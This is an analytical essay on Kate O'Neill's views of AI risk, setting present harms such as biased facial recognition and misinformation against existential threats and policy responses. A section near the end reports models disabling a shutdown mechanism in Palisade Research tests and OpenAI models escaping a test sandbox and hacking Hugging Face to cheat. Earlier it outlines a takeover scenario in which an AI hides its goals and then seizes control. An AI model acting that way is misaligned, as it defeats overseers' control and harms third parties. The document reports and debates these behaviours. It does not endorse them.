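# Kate O'Neill on AI risk: present harms and existential threats

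## Who Kate O'Neill is and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Kate O'Neill is an American author, speaker and consultant who advises companies on their decisions about technology, including AI. She calls herself the "Tech Humanist" and works from the premise that companies can make technology that serves both their business and the people who live with it. People disagree about whether to worry first about the harm that AI systems already do or the chance that far more capable systems will escape human control. O'Neill has written about both, though her emphasis has varied.

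O'Neill came to AI through business. She was one of Netflix's first 100 employees and created its first content management role. According to Coursalytics' speaker biography, *Kate O'Neill*, she also developed Toshiba America's first intranet and ran her own analytics agency. She now heads KO Insights, the advisory firm she founded. Its page for conference organisers, *Event Planner Resources*, lists Google, IBM, Microsoft and the United Nations among her clients. Google and Microsoft build AI systems, so she has clients in the industry whose conduct she judges in public.

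O'Neill is a strategist, not an AI researcher. Her SpeakerHub profile, *Kate O'Neill*, lists one degree, a BA in German from the University of Illinois at Chicago. Thinkers50, which added her in November 2025, ranks management thinkers. Her expertise is in how organisations make decisions. On technical questions, such as whether a model might resist being switched off, she relies on what researchers report, as most of her readers do.

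Three of her six books matter most here. *Tech Humanist* (2018) is about making technology better for both business and people. *A Future So Bright* (2021) sets out "strategic optimism", her term for naming the harms, choosing the best outcome within reach, and planning for both. *What Matters Next* (2025) is a guide for executives who feel that technology is moving too fast for them to decide well. It distinguishes the harms of acting too quickly from those of waiting too long, and proposes "ethical acceleration", meaning technology decisions that are both faster and better for people. Her firm KO Insights' own guide to the book, *What Matters Next Book Guide* (2025), presents the three as a trilogy and lists as a discussion topic why shortsightedness and "extreme longtermism" are both flawed. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh very heavily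 in what we do now, and it plays a large part in the dispute described below.

In *An Excerpt from What Matters Next*, O'Neill addresses managers as "leaders like you" and asks whether their choices are setting precedents that undermine privacy or that overzealous police could misuse. Passages like this make it easy to place her among those who put present harms first, but it is less clear whether she belongs there.

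### Two kinds of risk

Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. For example, a lender's scoring model may mark down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group, who then lose loans. This can happen without any further advance in AI.

In the research literature, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the usual AI example, a developer builds a system more capable than any human and gives it a goal that differs somewhat from what people want. Staying switched on, controlling more resources and keeping its goal unchanged would help the system reach almost any goal, so it pursues those things too. It hides the mismatch while people can still switch it off, and takes control once they can't. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*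 (Häggström, 2024) sets out this reasoning in more detail. Researchers disagree sharply about how plausible it is, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers.

In the glossary to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out that researchers who study social harms don't reserve "existential" for human extinction, but use it for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community. O'Neill also uses the word loosely, applying it to threats to human autonomy, some of which would not cause extinction.

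"Near-term" can also mislead. Bristow and colleagues observe that bias and discrimination will probably persist for a long time. Häggström wants to drop "long-term" for the other group of worries because many experts think the decisive advances could come within years. The distinction that matters is between harm that people can already document and harm that they fear.

### The two appeals of 2023

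Researchers had argued over these priorities for several years before two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought the dispute into the newspapers.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

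The letter also covered present harms. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away fulfilling jobs, in the same paragraph as they asked about losing control of civilisation. In their notes they cited both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a classic on existential risk, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. According to Bristow and colleagues, many researchers who worked on existing harms still objected that the letter gave speculative risks far too much room and neglected the damage the industry was already doing.

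The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* from May 2023, was a single sentence declaring that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a pause or mention present harms. The center, an American non-profit, said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build the most advanced systems.

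Within days, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology more than from the technology itself. In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

This objection combines two complaints. The first is that legislators, journalists and funders have limited time and money, and what they spend on extinction they cannot spend on biased hiring software. The second concerns companies' motives for talking about existential risk. Bristow and colleagues write that such talk can make a company's product sound powerful, help it recruit and attract investment, and steer regulators away from copyright or surveillance. A warning can be correct even if it benefits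 the company that issues it, and Bristow and colleagues are careful to separate these benefits from the question of whether the risk is real.

The argument about motive has come back strongly in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei, asked the US government in July to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. By September, reporters were asking what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggests the answer might be money and political aims before the midterm elections.

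In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects that suspicion. He points out that several company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, but it does not address scarcity, since even a sincere warning can crowd out other concerns.

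### What each side argues

The best short case for accountability is now *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, a 2025 position paper that Müller and Spielkamp wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention, but argue that what matters most is whether "we choose to govern the systems we are already building". As an example of the work they have in mind, they cite AlgorithmWatch's research on language models and elections in Germany and Switzerland, which found that the safeguards against misinformation did not reliably protect regional candidates.

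Müller and Spielkamp mainly target the expected-value calculation, in which an analyst multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. If the size includes everyone who might ever live, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp object that the 1 per cent comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency, as it would for a coin toss. They also deny that large enough numbers can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. And they describe how present harms could lead to disaster. Rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies coordinate badly, and countries that cannot coordinate cannot handle an existential threat. If they are right, work on present harms also protects against catastrophe, although they present this only as a plausible path and admit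 that the claim of neglect needs empirical research.

On the other side, Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly in the safety camp, argues first that people can probably build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control, and may do so fairly soon, because evolution produced human intelligence by crude local search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. Second, he argues that unless developers take great care, such a machine may end up with goals that give human welfare little or no priority. He concedes that the second step is not "literally proven", but thinks the support for it is strong enough that "we would be foolish to ignore it".

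Häggström also gives up the arithmetic that AlgorithmWatch attacks, at least in public debate. He calls appeals to distant generations needlessly roundabout when the people in danger are alive now. Even without counting future people, a 1 per cent chance of killing all of today's roughly eight billion people comes to some 80 million expected deaths. This greatly weakens the complaint that the unborn outweigh the living, but not the complaint about false precision, because the 1 per cent is still somebody's judgement. Much of the dispute is about how far to trust such judgements.

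Häggström also has some evidence on whether concern about extreme risks draws attention and money away from present harms. Erich Grunewald looked at measures of attention and funding after the 2023 appeals and found that work on present harms gained ground over the rest of that year. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about extreme risks showed more support for tackling present ones. Häggström himself says that neither result is conclusive, since the boom that followed ChatGPT could have lifted both subjects at once. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to safety research, but this doesn't show that work on present harms would otherwise have received the money. On the evidence so far, the claim that one concern takes attention and funding from the other looks weaker than its proponents suppose.

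Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas refuse to choose a side and call the division a "false binary". They argue that people disagree on many questions that do not sort them into two camps, including whether recent AI is a real leap, how much control companies have over where the technology goes, and whether powerful models should be open to all. Both supposed camps also tend to think that technology companies take their responsibilities too lightly, and they back many of the same regulations. Some disagreement remains, though. Bristow and his colleagues identify one root difference, how likely people think uncontrollable AI is, and a funder with one grant still has to choose which risk to address. But they do show that a person can, without contradiction, treat bias as urgent and consider loss of control the graver danger.

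### Where to find O'Neill's position

O'Neill appears to have published no formal risk assessment that lists hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and ranks them. The KO Insights website offers books, keynotes, a podcast and advisory services, but no such assessment. She came closest to a ranking in September 2025, in KO Insights' *UN Calls for AI Red Lines in Global Governance*, where she called bias and disclosure "speed bumps" and existential threats the "cliff edge", but gave no probabilities for either.

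Readers therefore have to piece together her view from work she produced for other purposes. Her books and interviews are the best sources for her settled principles and the harms she uses as examples, but she wrote the books to help managers make decisions, not to compare dangers. Her essays on AI warnings and open letters are closer to the subject of the dispute. However, they show what she emphasized in a given week in response to a given event, and a writer supporting a campaign will naturally emphasize its subject.

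Her most practical material is her advice to companies. In KO Insights' *The Anthropic Test*, for instance, she uses a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense to urge every organisation to define its "non-negotiables", the few uses of AI it will refuse to support even when they are legal and profitable. Such advice shows what she wants done, but only among the things a client can do. A retailer can fix a biased hiring tool this year but can do very little about human extinction, so the absence of extinction from her advice to retailers would be weak evidence that she dismisses it.

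## Her books and interviews: optimism as a plan, and harms already occurring

O'Neill set out her approach to technology's risks most fully in *A Future So Bright* (2021). Its central idea, strategic optimism, is a way of planning. Interviewers kept taking it as advice to look on the bright side, so to correct them she reprinted long passages from the book in KO Insights' *Toxic Positivity vs Optimism*.

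### Strategic optimism, step by step

In those passages, planners begin by describing the present honestly, including the harm that people already suffer. They list the possible outcomes, good and bad, and choose the best future they can envision for the most people. Then they write a plan to reach it, with goals and a timeline, and plans to reduce the risks. O'Neill wants most of the effort to go towards the good outcome. In Healthcare Design's *Bright Ideas* (2021), she went further, saying that once we admit the best outcomes are possible, "we are ethically obligated to pursue them".

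She also asks planners to prepare for success. In a 2021 podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Humanity at Scale with Kate O'Neill*, she said that most organisations list what could go wrong with a project but few ask what happens if it becomes wildly popular. Her example was Clubhouse, an audio chat app that let members send invitations only if they shared their whole phone address book. That sort of shortcut is tolerable in a small trial but becomes a serious privacy risk once the app is popular. O'Neill thinks a lot of technological harm happens this way, when a company repeats a careless decision millions of times.

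She rejects both utopia and dystopia as ways to think about the future. She argues that hardly anyone expects utopia, so a choice between the two leaves only dystopia, and people who expect dystopia stop looking for things they can do about it. She told the podcast that this way of thinking "reduces us to victims in our own future". This is a good objection to fatalism, but it doesn't show whether any particular dark forecast is correct. People who warn of an AI catastrophe often do so because they think someone can still prevent it, as the signatories of the 2023 appeals did.

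### Both-and thinking

O'Neill's rule for discussing technology is "both-and", which means considering its harms and benefits together. Kimberly Nevala, the podcast's host, raised the objection that this is just a way of having it both ways. O'Neill distinguished it from "both-side-ism", the assumption that if someone makes a statement, its opposite must be acceptable too, so that saying the world is round would oblige her to accept that it is also flat.

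AI can make wind farms more efficient, and facial recognition can harm Black communities. These claims are compatible, so we can accept both. When two claims conflict, O'Neill defers to the evidence and the scientific consensus. That works well for questions like the shape of the Earth, but it is much less help with existential risk. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable AI system would try to escape human control, so there is no consensus to defer to.

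### The harms she names

O'Neill told the podcast that AI can "amplify and scale our biases as well as our values". She locates bias in data sets, in algorithms and in the job roles that produce both. A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat the prejudices in them, and its designers can add more through what they tell it to optimise. She doesn't explain how job roles contribute, but she seems to mean that the jobs a company creates, and the people who fill them, determine which problems anyone notices. She doubts that anyone will ever fully untangle these sources of bias, so she asks companies to mitigate the harm and to give people from affected communities a leading part in decisions.

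Facial recognition is her most frequent example. She said that in "many, many cases" a match from surveillance footage had reached a criminal court without good grounds for believing it identified the right person, and that the harm fell mainly on Black and brown communities. She named no cases, but getAbstract's *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines* describes one that shows how the error happens, though not how often. After someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit, police ran grainy video through a recognition system, which returned a partial match with Robert Williams's driving licence photo. They arrested Williams, who was innocent, without investigating further, and he spent the night in jail.

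Her second complaint would apply even if the systems never made a mistake. In *Tech Humanist* (2018), she described Amazon selling real-time facial recognition to police in Orlando, Florida, and Washington County, Oregon, and warned that officers could use it to track protesters. A year later, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini gave Congress a similar warning in written testimony, citing explicit profiling of minorities in China as a documented abuse (Buolamwini, 2019). More accurate software would help people in Williams's position, but it would also make this kind of surveillance more effective.

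Her third example is social media. Platforms rank posts by how strongly users engage with them, and anger drives engagement, so a user who reacts angrily to one post will see more like it. In the 2021 interview, her main remedy was to teach people media and digital literacy, which would not change how platforms rank posts.

### The ten-year photo challenge

O'Neill's best-known warning about AI began with a joke on Twitter. In January 2019, millions of people were posting a photo of themselves from about ten years earlier next to a current one. She wrote that her younger self would have played along, but that she now wondered how someone could use the photos to train facial recognition.

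She developed the argument in *Wired*. Teaching software how faces age would require pictures of many people, ideally taken a known number of years apart. Facebook already had plenty of old photos, but they were often hard to date. According to CTV News' *Tech writer suggests '10 Year Challenge' may be collecting data* (2019), she pointed out that users were now supplying a "clean, simple, helpfully labeled set of then-and-now photos". She thought such data could help find missing children or target advertising, and that insurers might use it to judge who was ageing quickly. CBS News' *Is the "10 Year Challenge" on Facebook a privacy scheme* noted that there was no evidence of insurers doing this.

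Facebook replied that it had not started the trend, that the photos were already on its site and that it gained nothing from them. O'Neill said in Marketplace's *Could a meme be helping facial recognition software?* (2019) that she had never meant to suggest Facebook was behind it, and that the challenge "could be perfectly innocuous". But Facebook's claim to gain nothing was doubtful because, as a columnist at Fortune (2019) observed, many older people and new Instagram users were probably uploading pictures the company had never had.

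Her critics had better arguments. Search Engine Journal's *Yes, Facebook's '10 Year Challenge' WAS Just a Harmless Meme* explained that Facebook had trained its DeepFace system years before on 4.4 million images of 4,030 people whom users had already tagged. It also examined the top 100 images under one of the hashtags and found that roughly 70 per cent were drawings, animals, objects and logos rather than photos of people. A columnist in the NZ Herald added that Facebook would be risking an enormous scandal for a small benefit.

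These points make it very unlikely that Facebook planned the challenge. They are weaker evidence against the involvement of an outsider without Facebook's archive, which O'Neill had also raised as a possibility, because ordinary face-detection software could discard most of the drawings and logos. Also, DeepFace was built to tell whether two photos show the same person, not to predict how a face will age. Still, nobody in this debate produced evidence that anyone had trained a system on the photos.

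O'Neill returned to the subject when people began uploading photos for ChatGPT to turn into caricatures. In KO Insights' *When Training Data Becomes Targeting Data* (2026), she wrote that her earlier concern had been "pattern recognition" rather than paranoia, and that we now know our data trains these systems. She is right about the general practice, and her critic at Search Engine Journal supplied some of the best evidence for it, because Facebook had not told users what their tags were for. But the essay offers nothing new about the 2019 photos, so it doesn't confirm the specific suspicion that made her article famous.

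Her emphasis has changed as well. In 2019 she told Marketplace that "we have to be responsible for safeguarding our own data". By 2026 she asked for systems designed around meaningful consent and for guardrails before surveillance became more entrenched.

### Meta and the end of fact-checking

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and adopt community notes, a system X already used. Volunteers write short corrections, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if enough raters with different political views agree that it is helpful.

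In KO Insights' *Meta's Fact-Checking Retreat*, O'Neill criticized Meta's decision to step back from fact-checking. She argued that the decision had consequences and could not be neutral, because Meta's algorithms already decide what people see. She also thought the new system would fail, because a platform that relies on users to judge what is true while ranking posts by engagement creates "perfect conditions for the spread of compelling falsehoods". She gave no data on how either system performed.

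The old fact-checking system was not very good. Ilana Strauss, a former Facebook fact-checking contractor, described queues of thousands of flagged posts, most of which nobody would ever review. *Meta Is Ditching Fact-Checkers. That Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster* (Strauss, 2025) cites one count of about 14 completed Facebook checks a day across all the American partners, and another finding that they completed fewer than half within a week. Many conservatives also distrusted the fact-checkers. Strauss favours combining crowds and professionals, and runs a project that does so.

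The strongest evidence for community notes comes from the platform X, where Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) tracked reposts of more than 237,000 fact-checked posts. They compared the change in sharing after a note appeared with the change among posts without one. According to the University of Giessen's summary of the research, *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a note cut the later spread of a misleading post by 61.2 per cent on average and made its author much more likely to delete it. However, notes often arrived after most of the spread had already happened.

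Most notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reported on an analysis of 1.76 million notes written on X between January 2021 and March 2025, which found that more than 90 per cent were never published. EFCSN (2025), a European network of fact-checkers, cited research in which published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, quoted a Meta executive as saying in September 2025 that users had written 15,000 notes, of which the company had published 900, or 6 per cent. EFCSN and Full Fact both have an interest in the survival of professional fact-checking, but the figures they cite come from other sources.

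Meta has since said that its American pilot produces twice as many notes a day as independent fact-checkers produced fact-checks. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined whether the notes addressed the same falsehoods. Only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent on X.

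According to MLex's *Meta warned that community notes may fall short in tackling misinformation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in March 2026 that community notes might not work as a primary tool against misinformation. The Board did not judge Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the US. X has begun letting AI accounts write notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. This should produce more drafts, but people still have to agree on a note before it appears.

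O'Neill was therefore right that notes would leave much misinformation uncorrected, but she was too dismissive of the notes, which seem to work well when they appear in time. These figures don't show whether Meta's users now see more falsehoods than they did under the previous system, which produced 14 checks a day.

### Does strategic optimism weigh risks?

In all these cases, O'Neill identifies a harm and asks someone to reduce it. She says much less about what to do when nobody can fully separate a harm from a benefit. Suppose a company has an AI system that will almost certainly improve medical care for millions of people, but carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe that no plan can remove. Strategic optimism involves acknowledging and planning for both, but it doesn't provide a way to decide whether to release the system.

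O'Neill comes closest to stating a rule in her keynote *Tech Humanism*, where she says the aim is "the best futures or at least the least damaging futures for the most people". The two halves of this rule can conflict when a company is deciding whether to release a system, since the best likely future may require releasing it while the least damaging one probably requires holding it back. The phrase "for the most people" is also a problem, because a facial recognition system could benefit a majority while harming a minority. O'Neill clearly wouldn't accept that trade, but her objection comes from concern for the people harmed rather than from the rule.

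This gap matters little for most business decisions, because a company can release a product cautiously, watch what happens and correct it, but it matters a great deal for harms that nobody can undo. In *Optimism in Business*, O'Neill speaks of preventing or mitigating the worst outcomes, but extinction could not be mitigated afterwards. She told the Pondering AI podcast that some effects of climate change were already "unfixable", but she didn't set out a separate rule for such cases. She also doesn't estimate probabilities, and wrote in KO Insights' *Approaching 2021 with Strategic Optimism*, "I don't really traffic in predictions."

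These principles are settled. She paired technology's promise with its dangers in *Tech Humanist* and was still doing so in 2026, when she wrote that "optimism without accountability is just willful blindness". Her older interviews are a much poorer guide to her views on later AI systems. When she spoke to Pondering AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, the AI under discussion mostly recognised faces or ranked posts, so her silence about systems that might resist human control is weak evidence of what she thinks of them.

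She mentioned the subject briefly that year when Healthcare Design asked her what people fear about technology. She said that many talk about a robot uprising but worry more about losing their jobs or being overwhelmed by change. The remark describes other people's fears and doesn't show how likely she thought an uprising was. Her own list of large threats also differed from that of most AI safety researchers. O'Neill's *A Future So Bright Book Guide* (2025) names climate change, automation's effect on work, and misinformation among the "exponential changes and existential threats" facing humanity, in her usual loose sense of "existential".

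In a later interview about *What Matters Next*, O'Neill made her bluntest remark, calling longtermism "malarkey" and out of step with the lives of real people, according to TWiT's *From Silicon Valley Bubbles to Strategic Optimism*, an AI-written summary that a person reviewed. Rejecting longtermism does not amount to dismissing existential risk, because Häggström's case for taking that risk seriously does not depend on longtermism.

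## Her responses to the AI boom, open letters and warnings of catastrophe

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies rushed to find uses for it. O'Neill, who studied linguistics, was less surprised than most, and said on a podcast that it was "what I have seen coming for a really long time", according to TWiT. In 2023 she worried mostly that executives would buy AI for the wrong reasons.

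### AI is not a strategy

On 23 April 2023 O'Neill published *The Human Side of Digital Transformation* on the KO Insights website. She told executives that AI is a tool and "not a strategy", and that a company should work out what it is for and how it wants to treat its customers and staff before asking whether AI would help. She repeated the point in the podcast interview, where she called "What's your AI strategy?" the wrong question. The advice is sensible, but it would apply to almost any new technology and has little to do with the particular dangers of AI.

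The essay came out a month after the letter calling for a pause and about five weeks before the statement on extinction. O'Neill didn't mention the letter. She was writing for managers about digital transformation, so the essay doesn't show what she thought of either appeal.

She opened another guide on the KO Insights website, about scaling AI in business, by setting aside the AI "of science fiction" and the AI "that promises to take over the world". This is an ordinary way to tell a business audience that the advice will be practical, though it also sounds dismissive. She wrote similarly about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only answering questions. She said on the site that "breathless tech hype machines" were promoting it as the ultimate competitive advantage.

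According to TWiT, she also attributed the hype to Silicon Valley's leaders, including Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, who she said live in a bubble that makes it hard to see how much change other people can handle. She thought other companies and individuals could push back by choosing what to buy and adopt. That could work against a product nobody needs, but it would do much less about a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally.

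### Speed bumps and the cliff edge

O'Neill wrote most directly about catastrophic risk in September 2025. On 22 September, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". These red lines would rule out certain uses or behaviours of AI in advance. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers cited existing agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

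Journalists began asking O'Neill whether such limits were realistic and who would enforce them. She answered in an essay on KO Insights that red lines go far beyond the bias and disclosure that dominate public discussion. "These are important, yes. But those are the speed bumps," she wrote. "The cliff edge is up ahead."

O'Neill ranks the risks more sharply than the campaign does. The signatories listed engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations in one sentence, without putting any first. The organisers came closer to her view when they described recent cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide as "early glimpses of far greater dangers", but they didn't call bias a lesser problem.

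O'Neill's list of existential threats includes AI systems that resist shutdown commands, AI that copies itself, AI that infiltrates other AI systems, and AI that could manipulate or control critical infrastructure on its own. She also lists autonomous weapons, which she says are attracting billions in investment while operating with little human oversight or public scrutiny.

O'Neill never mentions extinction. She defines the threats as ones that could "fundamentally alter our relationship with technology and potentially threaten human autonomy", which is much broader than the research definition of existential risk. Under her definition, an AI system that took over a country's power grid would count even if engineers regained control a week later. She also includes a present-day example, citing reports that armies have already used autonomous weapons in Libya. In all her examples, people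 lose the ability to decide or to intervene. That is a reasonable thing to fear most, but it means her "cliff edge" does not fully match the extinction risk that Häggström and the 2023 signatories had in mind.

One of her supporting arguments is weak. She says Europe has "already codified this distinction" in the EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. The Act does place extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models. But it also classes hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk, largely because it can discriminate. European law therefore treats some biased systems as a serious hazard.

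On enforcement, O'Neill argues that the UN is a good place for ambition but that "teeth come from member states and regional regulators". She again points to the EU, where regulators can monitor the market, check that products comply and impose penalties. For military AI she cites the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sets out ten measures for human control and accountability. The declaration isn't legally binding, so it doesn't provide the enforcement she asks for.

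She also responds to the objection that it is too late because companies worth trillions of dollars won't accept rules that hurt their business. She replies that we have to act "as if" guardrails can work, since nobody will build them otherwise. She advises campaigners to ask for somewhat more than they hope to get, because governments will water down whatever they propose. This strategic optimism about diplomacy is a good reason to try, but it isn't evidence that rival governments will agree to anything.

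### Can a system without understanding be dangerous?

In discussing shutdown, O'Neill says that generative models have "no real understanding of their output", but also that research suggests "an emergent tendency for models to learn self-preservation". These claims seem to conflict, because it's hard to see how a model that doesn't understand anything could want to survive.

The best-known findings came from Palisade Research, an American non-profit, in 2025. Its researchers gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even after the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had to both finish the problems and let the shutdown happen.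 When the DeepMind researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer wording, which reduced the behaviour but didn't end it in every model.

These results look more like attempts to finish a task than attempts to stay alive, so O'Neill's term "self-preservation" is too strong. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Häggström's argument applies to any system that pursues a goal, even one that doesn't fear death.

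An incident in July 2026 illustrates the same point with higher stakes. In *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, Pringle (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI said the models had gone "to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

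It makes little difference to Hugging Face whether those models understood what they were doing. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, makes the same point about a submarine, which can fire a nuclear missile at you even if you can prove that nothing inside it really swims. So O'Neill is right that a system without understanding could be dangerous in the way she fears. But the catastrophic scenario requires a model that can resist for long against people determined to switch it off, and the evidence doesn't show that a model could do this.

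In a TEDx talk published in December 2025, she used the same premise to describe a less dramatic danger. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, she said people were making critical decisions based on "statistically probable words". Her example was a hospital chief executive considering a multi-million-dollar diagnostic system. A language model's output described the system to the executive as offering enhanced clinical decision support with 95 per cent accuracy. O'Neill wanted the executive to ask what that phrase would mean for a doctor or patient. She argued that the system might suggest a correct diagnosis but couldn't see the worry in a patient's eyes, or tell that "I'm fine" means something different from a teenager than from an elderly person.

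In the talk, she feared that people's ability to make meaning was being "not just delegated but gradually surrendered". This helps explain why she could worry about both chatbots and shutdown. With chatbots, people give up their judgement because a machine sounds convincing, while with shutdown, a machine stops them from using it. Both are losses of human autonomy, though only the second could plausibly happen against everyone's will.

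### Do the big fears crowd out the small ones?

By May 2026, according to PPC Land, O'Neill was arguing that "consciousness is not the threshold for responsibility", and that speculation about whether AI is becoming conscious distracts from the harm it does now. She added that AI companies benefit when users believe a chatbot cares about them, and that competition for market share drives the companies to make more dramatic claims. PPC Land connects her argument to a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 16-year-old who died. They say their son had become psychologically dependent on the company's chatbot.

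Her complaint about the consciousness debate is consistent with what she wrote about the cliff edge. A system can be dangerous without being conscious, as the submarine example shows, so she could dismiss the debate about machine feelings and still worry about machines that evade control.

Others still make this complaint about warnings of catastrophe. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argues that what he calls "criti-hype", criticism that makes a technology look more powerful, masks everyday harms. He complains that journalists repeat round numbers for the chance of extinction and rarely ask what supports them.

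Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results later. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present effects on society or its potential benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various risks.

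The catastrophic headlines made the first group more worried about catastrophe but left them just as worried about immediate harms as before. If catastrophe crowded out other concerns, their worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms to begin with.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it agrees with Friedrich's experiment. But it measures what people say shortly after reading a few headlines, not how legislators and funders divide their time and money. The experiments also didn't cover consciousness, so they can't settle O'Neill's own version of the complaint. They do make it much harder to argue that hearing about extinction makes the public stop caring about bias.

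Some policies would address both present harms and existential threats. Lazar and colleagues, who criticized the extinction statement, wanted institutions that reduce existing risks while preparing society better for new ones. For example, a regulator empowered to inspect a model for bias would already have the access and some of the staff it needs to test whether the model resists shutdown.

### The answer to Bill Gates

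On 26 August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an essay of nearly 6,000 words saying the world was not preparing for AI. According to Pringle, he named three main risks: many jobs will vanish for good, AI will make criminals and bioterrorists more capable, and AI companions could stunt children's development. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he also told an interviewer that the warning lights for several risks, including control of AI, were "flashing either yellow or red". Gates said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down globally, but didn't expect one.

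O'Neill replied the same day in KO Insights' *There Is No AI Plan Because Nobody Wants to Be Wrong*. She agreed there was no plan and asked why. Gates had proposed new national and international institutions, jobs set aside for humans, and taxes on AI use and robots. Each would require someone to commit before the evidence is complete, and she thinks governments and companies now treat that as reckless. So they ask for better data, and by the time it arrives the decision has changed.

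Her model for doing better is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss in 1985, researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine was the cause, but two years later governments agreed to halve production of CFCs, the main suspected chemicals. They also included a procedure for tightening the schedule as the science improved, without sending the treaty back to every country for ratification. Only adding a new substance required a full amendment. Governments used the quick procedure six times, and the 50 per cent cut became a complete phase-out.

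O'Neill calls this an "adjustment provision", and it has three parts:

- a commitment to a direction, with the uncertain amounts in a separate schedule
- a named person or body who can change the schedule by an agreed process
- a date for looking again, along with the specific finding that would change the plan

This fills part of the gap in strategic optimism, because it calls for acting on a serious risk before anyone has proved it. It also answers those who want firm evidence of danger before restraining AI, since continuing to build in the meantime is also a decision. O'Neill's own reason for hurrying is more immediate. She cites research from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab showing that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady for their older colleagues. She argues that waiting harms people graduating this year, though it doesn't harm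 institutions.

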